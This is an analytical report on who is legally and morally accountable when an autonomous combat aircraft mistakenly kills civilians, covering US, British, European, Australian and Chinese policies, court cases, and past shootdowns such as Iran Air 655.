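Negotiators were still working on one in late November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported. They had little time because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take control in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain. Democrats wrote most of the Senate's text on autonomous weapons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so the provisions could return next year even if this bill fails.

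### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The command that Hegseth announced in September would build up and supply uncrewed forces for all the armed services. Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads Project Agincourt, the team planning the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team wants to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027.

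The legal and financial basis for the command is unsettled. Vincent says a new combatant command must be authorised by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that the special powers Hegseth wants over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command under another name. By December, support for this in Congress looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money was to come from a separate budget bill that might not pass either. The November memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers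 if Congress does not act.

The published plans do not move the approval of autonomous weapons to the new command. But the Senate bill would give it authority over operational testing, and the command's mission is to build uncrewed forces rapidly. A commander responsible for both could let the need for speed influence judgements about whether a weapon was ready. The Pentagon's test office is supposed to guard against this, but it may have a much smaller budget.

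The directive assigns design, testing and training duties to the armed services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which can already buy its own equipment. Other combatant commands have duties only as users. If the Autonomous Warfare Command began buying weapons, the directive would also need a small correction to give that command a developer's duties.

### Responsibility in other armed forces

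Of the countries discussed here, only the United States has published a directive that names the particular officials who approve autonomous weapons. The other countries' policies identify responsible people at different points and with varying precision.

| Country or programme | Before the weapon enters service | When forces use it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Three senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt | Commanders and operators |
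| Britain | A senior officer for responsible AI in each defence organisation, and lawyers who review new weapons | Commanders and operators |
| Franco-German-Spanish fighter | Each government under its own rules | The national chain of command |
| Australia | Designers, testers, lawyers and trainers, each at their own stage | Commanders and operators |
| China | No official named in its public papers | People in general terms |

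#### Britain

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore, in principle, send an uncrewed fighter to clear a defined area without anyone approving each attack. The policy is close to the American one and just as hard to turn into a test, because officials decide in each case what the context requires.

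JSP 936, a set of rules the ministry published in November 2024, is more specific about who must act. It applies to all defence AI, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the more serious ones to senior officials. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also review the legality of new weapons.

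British military aviation has an older model of personal responsibility. After a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people, an inquiry blamed poor safety management. The ministry then made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they oversee. The system covers accidents, so it wouldn't establish who answers for an unlawful attack. But it shows that an air force can make a named person responsible for a particular risk before the aircraft takes off. It would be natural to extend the system to uncrewed fighters by appointing a duty holder for target identification.

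#### The Franco-German-Spanish fighter

The ethics work on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) began in 2019, when Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, brought together engineers, officials, academics and church representatives to discuss how it should use AI. Airbus specialists later wrote a white paper, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, which tested a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI on military tasks such as identifying targets. The checklist includes human oversight, reliability, transparency and accountability. The EU wrote it with civilian uses in mind, and the EU's AI law excludes systems used only for military purposes.

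The group was mainly German and had no power to approve or forbid anything. It was useful because it raised questions while engineers could still change the design, such as what a pilot must see before accepting that an object is a target. An American programme has to show at about the same stage that its design allows human judgement, but American officials can stop the programme.

France's defence ethics committee addressed command in more detail in a 2021 opinion. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, if a commander sets the mission and its limits and the machine cannot change them on its own. An FQ-44 that attacked a selected flight would fit this description fairly easily. One that cleared an area might also fit if the commander's limits counted as sufficient control, so the French distinction does not settle this hardest case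 either.

France, Germany and Spain would each have had to review their joint fighter under their own legal obligations, and each would have written its own rules of engagement. The manufacturers would have had to meet the strictest country's requirements or build different settings for each country. France and Germany have abandoned the fighter, but the same problem will arise if they keep the shared network and use it to pass targets between their aircraft.

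#### Australia

*Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, describes control as something many people exercise throughout a weapon's life. Designers build in limits, testers measure performance, lawyers review the weapon, instructors train its users, and commanders issue orders and rules of engagement. After an attack, officers assess the result.

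Under this approach, the E-7A operator who authorised the MQ-28's missile shot in December 2025 exercised only part of the control over it. Others had decided which missile the jet could carry, what information the operator would see and what orders the aircraft would accept. This realistically describes how armed forces work, and it avoids putting the whole burden on someone who may have only seconds to decide. But each person may assume that someone at another stage has checked the difficult part. American policy reduces that risk by requiring three officials to approve the weapon as a whole, unless an exemption applies.

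*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 Australian defence research report, advises project teams to establish who is responsible for an AI system and to keep a record that others can trace. The report did not set government policy.

#### China

In its papers for the Geneva talks, China defines unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. It proposed a five-part definition in 2018 and used it again in 2022 to separate unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and be able to learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

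Few air forces would want a weapon that met all five conditions, because nobody could stop it from attacking its own side. An FQ-44 that cleared an area without supervision would fall outside the definition if it accepted a recall order, distinguished fighters from airliners or did not learn during the mission. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would be much broader, because it could cover even a weapon with a working off switch.

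The 2022 paper adds that acceptable weapons must remain under human control, obey the law of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. Read strictly, the last condition would rule out a jet that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operators, which American policy could permit. It is unclear whether China would apply the condition to its own aircraft. China has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons, but it has not published a procedure showing who carries out the reviews. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for accountability and operator training but does not specify which officer would be responsible for an attack.

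## Who answers when an autonomous aircraft kills the wrong people

A policy can name the people responsible for a weapon without giving a court grounds to punish any of them. Suppose an F-22 pilot orders an FQ-44 to clear an area of enemy military aircraft. The mission commander has limited the FQ-44 to two hours in a block of airspace closed to civilian traffic. The enemy flies patrol aircraft converted from airliners, so one of the software's target profiles resembles a Boeing 737. A civilian 737 with 180 people aboard leaves its route to avoid a storm and enters the block. The software labels it an enemy patrol aircraft and gives the F-22 pilot 12 seconds to object. The pilot is busy with two other contacts and does nothing, so the FQ-44 fires and kills everyone aboard the airliner.

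### The fighter pilot

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. A prosecutor must prove that the pilot meant to attack and knew the target was civilian. A mistake about the target is a defence if it means the pilot lacked that knowledge. The pilot either believed the triangle on the display marked a patrol aircraft or never considered it, and would almost certainly be acquitted. In any case, the United States has not joined the court.

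In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence could not. Missing one contact among several in 12 seconds looks like negligence at most.

As a soldier in a war between states, the pilot also has immunity from prosecution for killing that the law of war permits. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, even though they may have thought they were helping to shoot down a military aircraft. The court found that they were not entitled to a soldier's immunity, so such a mistake would not have excused them.

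Some offences in American military law don't require intent. Dereliction of duty covers a service member who neglects a duty they knew or should have known about. Negligent homicide requires a death caused by a lack of ordinary care, and involuntary manslaughter requires more serious negligence, with culpable disregard for the foreseeable consequences. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires operators to use "appropriate care", which could help establish the duty, but it doesn't specify how many contacts a pilot should check in 12 seconds to meet that standard.

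Investigators could test whether the pilot was careless by putting 20 other F-22 pilots in a simulator and replaying the same minute. If 15 of them also let the attack go ahead, it would be hard to call the pilot careless. The prosecution would have a much better case if an air traffic controller had radioed a warning about a diverted airliner and the pilot had acknowledged it.

### The mission commander

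Commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge, which makes this doctrine attractive to people looking for somebody to hold responsible for an autonomous weapon.

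Command responsibility probably fails here because no subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and the pilot apparently didn't. The doctrine was made for commanders who let their troops murder prisoners, not for those whose equipment makes mistakes. Just Security finds it unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on a group of tanks would be responsible under it if drones later hunted the scattered tanks unlawfully.

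A prosecutor could instead charge the commander over the decision to send the jet. The case would depend on what testers had told the commander about the software. If the commander expected 20 airliners to stray into the block and the software mislabelled one airliner in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong label would be about 0.2%. At one in 100, it would be about 18%. Even 18% falls well short of knowing that civilians will die, but it could support a charge of recklessness or negligence if the commander knew the figure and sent the jet anyway.

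The commander in this example had closed the block of airspace to civilian traffic and expected no airliners. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the closure was inadequate, perhaps because a weather forecast made diversions likely, and would rely more on records of the planning meeting than on evidence from the flight.

### The officials who approved the weapon

American law has no specific offence of approving a weapon that turns out to be unsafe. If the FQ-44 had passed the Pentagon's senior review and then proved unsafe, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as a military officer, could in theory have faced a charge of dereliction. Military law generally doesn't apply to the under secretaries who would also have approved it, because they are civilians.

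A war crimes charge would again require knowledge. Officials who had read a report of 30,000 correct identifications could reasonably say they trusted it. That defense would be weaker if the report also stated that nobody had tested the software on airliners that resembled enemy patrol aircraft.

The victims' families could not get money from the officials either. When somebody sues a federal employee for negligence at work, American law normally makes the government the defendant instead. The officials would be more likely to face dismissal or a difficult hearing in Congress. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, its personnel remain responsible for how AI is developed and used, but breaking those principles is not in itself a crime.

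### The software maker

Families who bring a product liability suit against a manufacturer have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, but they don't have to prove that anyone meant harm. In this case they might argue that the software should have been able to tell a civilian 737 from a converted one, and that a reasonable alternative design could have done so.

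Military suppliers have a special defence, which comes from a case about a helicopter. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned after a crash complained that the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract had required that design. The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates the three conditions under which the defence protects a supplier:

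1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew the specifications involved.

An official can approve a drawing of an escape hatch but cannot check a neural network's weights in the same way. The Air Force might specify an error rate, a list of target types and a message format, but leave the company to decide how the software recognises a patrol aircraft. The defence usually fails when the specifications did not cover the feature that caused the harm, so the company might not meet the first condition. It would have a better case if the Air Force had supplied the target profile or insisted on particular training data.

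The families would also have to overcome *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a Ninth Circuit decision about Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. Relatives of the dead sued the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system over alleged design defects. The court rejected the suit, holding that neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force in wartime.

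The court gave three reasons for shielding combat from negligence suits. Congress did not want troops to hesitate for fear of being sued. War harms huge numbers of innocent people, so compensating only those harmed by negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish service members for acts taken to save their own lives. The first and third reasons fit a software company poorly, because an engineer choosing training data in peacetime has time to be careful, and nobody's life depended on the FQ-44 firing at a 737.

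The Supreme Court's six-to-three decision in *Hencely* in April 2026 may have weakened *Koohi*. In 2016, an employee working under the contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision, and a soldier disabled by the bomb sued the company. The Court allowed the suit because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. It said any protection based on combat should cover only conduct that can fairly be treated as the military's own.

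The software maker would argue that a shot fired within the commander's limits was the military's own act. The families would reply that the commander had ordered attacks on military aircraft, so software that attacked an airliner departed from its instructions, much as Fluor did. Both arguments are plausible. The passengers also differ from the soldier in *Hencely*, who was on the American side. The jet fired at them, and under *Koohi* such people are owed no duty of care.

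Congress could settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists options including a law protecting contractors more broadly and another limiting protection to contractors who follow specific government commands. It also describes the dissenting judges' fear that negligence suits would force the disclosure of sensitive combat records. In the airliner case, the families would need those records to prove a defect, and the government could ask a judge to keep them secret.

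### The state

A state is responsible under international law if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Nobody has to prove that a particular person was at fault. Attribution is easy in this case, because the acts of a country's armed forces count as its own even when those forces exceed their orders. The government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software, which is part of its equipment.

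Proving a breach is harder. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, states amended the main treaty on civil aviation to say that they must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A government could reply that the law of war applies instead, and that an honest mistake made after reasonable checks does not breach it. The case would then again depend on what the commander, the testers and the pilot did to avoid hitting an airliner. In May 2025, in a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands, the council of the UN's aviation agency found that Russia had broken the rule on civil aircraft when Flight 17 was shot down.

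Families would find it much harder to make the state pay. In *Koohi*, the relatives also sued the United States, which allows some negligence suits against itself but not over wartime combat. The Ninth Circuit ruled that an undeclared war counted as wartime, and that the result would be the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. The judges added that it made no difference "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". Courts in other countries generally give foreign governments immunity for military acts, so compensation tends to depend on negotiations between governments.

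### The responsibility gap

The legal tests might leave nobody to punish simply because nobody behaved badly enough. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that autonomous machines can cause harms for which no person can *fairly* be blamed. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, set out the general argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
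2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives its user that control by describing how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves otherwise, its maker is to blame.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be blamed fairly.
5. People will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

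One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and later falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned after landing.

The third premise fits the FQ-44 only partly. If the Air Force freezes the software before take-off, the jet that shoots down the airliner follows the same rules that testers examined. Matthias would answer that even a fixed neural network is a black box, which people can test but not read. He also denies that an error rate helps to assign blame, because it does not rule out any particular error.

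People can be to blame for harm they could not predict exactly. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child will run into the road, but we still blame the driver for taking an unreasonable risk. In the same way, a commander who knew that the software mistook one airliner in 100 for a patrol aircraft could be to blame for sending the autonomous aircraft near an air route. But if the error rate was very low, the commander was careful and the company tested thoroughly, there may be nobody to blame, as can happen when a bridge collapses in a freak storm.

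Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. His version starts from a moral claim about killing:

1. War can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Enemies deserve at least that much respect, and their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if the weapon made a choice they could neither predict nor control.
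3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
5. Using such a weapon in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to take the blame. His main example is an aircraft that correctly identifies soldiers as surrendering and deliberately bombs them, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

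The airliner case is different because the software did make an error. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough for the same rule to apply. The FQ-44 seems closer to artillery than to his imagined aircraft, because it matches sensor data to a profile and has no reasons of its own for killing the passengers. The second and third premises become more persuasive as software takes on more of the commander's reasoning, for example by deciding which kinds of target are worth attacking.

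### Accepting the risk and sharing the blame

Many soldiers would say that the commander accepts responsibility by sending the weapon. Sparrow replies that this punishes officers for choices they did not control. That is a good argument against convicting a commander of murdering 180 people, but the commander can still be blamed for carelessly deploying the jet, because the commander had full control over that decision.

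Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. An air force general who did so would have a strong reason to demand better tests, and the victims' families would know who had to answer to them. But volunteering for blame does not make a person guilty, and a court could not properly imprison the general for an error that no one could have prevented. The proposal makes more sense if the general's penalty is to resign and explain what happened, while the government pays compensation.

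Another reply is that responsibility is shared. The engineers chose the training data, the testers missed the converted airliners, officials accepted the test report, the commander chose the area, and the pilot did not object. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The paper argues that it makes little sense to say a weapon makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them, so its decisions should be traced back to the people who built it.

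Shared responsibility fits the airliner case well, but it can let everyone off lightly. If five people each made a small mistake that would have been harmless alone, none of them may deserve a serious penalty for 180 deaths. An air force can reduce this problem by giving one named person a specific duty beforehand, such as confirming that testers have tried the software on every airliner common in the region, so that an omission would be that person's failure.

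### The pilot as a moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a common pattern in accidents with automated systems. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports blamed human error, and the operators had indeed switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level, and an indirect reading misled the operators. Managers had also kept the plant running despite knowing about a troublesome filter.

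Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver was partly at fault because she had been looking at a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers.

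The F-22 pilot would be in a similar position. A recording would show that the pilot had 12 seconds to stop the attack and did not press the button, which any court or newspaper could understand. Explaining why a neural network confused two kinds of 737 might take experts months, and much of the evidence would be secret. The company and the Air Force would both have reason to blame the pilot for the deaths, because the same software would be running on hundreds of other jets.

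A veto can make this worse because it adds a person who could have prevented the deaths, even if that person had little chance of noticing the error. Requiring a pilot to approve each shot raises a similar problem. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot who relies on AI to mark targets as friend or foe is still responsible when the AI marks a target wrongly. A pilot who approved a shot based on a false label would look guiltier than one who failed to object, but might have known just as little.

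Pilots do not always deserve this excuse, and armed forces do not always blame the nearest operator. The Army, for instance, disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootings of 2003. A fair investigation would compare what the pilot knew with what the pilot could have done in the time available.

### Two shootings in which people decided

Supporters of human control often say it keeps somebody accountable. Two American shootings test that claim, because in both cases people identified the targets and chose to fire.

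On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from a shared civilian and military airport. The crew fired about seven minutes after take-off. The Navy's investigators checked the crew's reports of a descending F-14 against the ship's data tapes and attributed the errors largely to stress and expectation. They found that the captain had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. They recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against it.

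On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone. The pilots flew close to look at the helicopters but mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. When the lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement about the type. The crew of a radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the pilots. The helicopters were also using the wrong code for that area in one of the electronic identification checks. Investigators blamed the pilots, the radar crew and poor coordination between the Army and the Air Force.

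| | Iran Air 655 (1988) | Black Hawks (1994) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290 | 26 |
| Courts martial | None | One radar aircraft officer, acquitted |
| Other charges | None | Negligent homicide charges against the wingman, later dropped |
| Career penalties | None | Critical letters on file, and flying bans for both pilots and some of the radar crew |
| Payments | $61.8 million to Iranian victims' families in a 1996 settlement, without admitting liability | $100,000 for each foreign victim |

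The two shootings killed 316 people and led to one trial and no convictions. The captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal for his time in command. The lead F-15 pilot, who made the first wrong identification, had immunity from prosecution in return for his testimony. The officer who stood trial had not fired a weapon, and he and his supporters said the Air Force was using him as a scapegoat.

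A human in the loop therefore does not guarantee that anyone will be punished for a mistaken attack. Military law forgives many honest mistakes in combat, whether a person or a machine identified the target. If the FQ-44's pilot and commander escaped conviction, the software would not be the only reason, and they would be treated much like the people in these cases.

Human decisions did provide other kinds of accountability. Investigators could question the people who fired, learn what they had believed and compare their accounts with the recordings. After 1994 the Air Force could remove particular people from flying. Nobody can question a neural network in the same way, although engineers can run it again on the same data, which they cannot do with a sailor. Apart from providing someone to punish afterwards, human control may also prevent some mistaken attacks.

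### The records an investigation would need

The *Vincennes* tapes were valuable because they contradicted what honest witnesses remembered. Investigators would depend even more on recordings after an attack by an autonomous jet. Department of Defense policy already requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the data sources and technologies in these weapons. For the airliner case, investigators would need at least the following.

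| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Orders, with the times they were sent and received | Whether the commander's limits covered this attack, and which version of them the jet was following |
| Exact software version, including the network's weights and target profiles | Whether the jet flew with the software that officials had approved |
| Raw sensor data, including any transponder signals | Whether the jet had evidence that the 737 was civilian |
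| The software's labels and confidence scores | When the error began, and whether the software had doubts it did not display |
| A copy of the pilot's display, with radio calls and control inputs | What the pilot could have noticed in 12 seconds |
| Test reports, legal reviews, approvals and waivers | Who knew about the weakness before the flight |

Keeping the raw sensor data matters most. A log that stores only "enemy patrol aircraft, 97%" would show that the software was wrong but not why. Storage need not be a serious obstacle, since a recorder taking in 100 megabits a second would collect 45 gigabytes in an hour, which fits on a cheap memory card. The full output of a modern radar could be much larger, though. The jet should also send a short summary over its data link when it can, in case the enemy shoots it down on the way home.

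Engineers could then replay the data through the same software and change one thing at a time. If the software recognised the airliner after they restored a transponder signal it had discarded, they would have found a likely cause. They would also need the same type of processor, because Lockheed's AlphaDogfight team found that tiny differences between graphics chips could turn a win into a loss.

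The Air Force and the software company would hold nearly all of these records, and the contents could harm both. An independent investigator with security clearance could examine them without publishing the jet's weaknesses, and could give the families a finding on who had made which mistake. The Air Force would have to preserve the evidence before it corrected the fault. If it updated every FQ-44 the following week and kept no copy of the old software, nobody could run the test.
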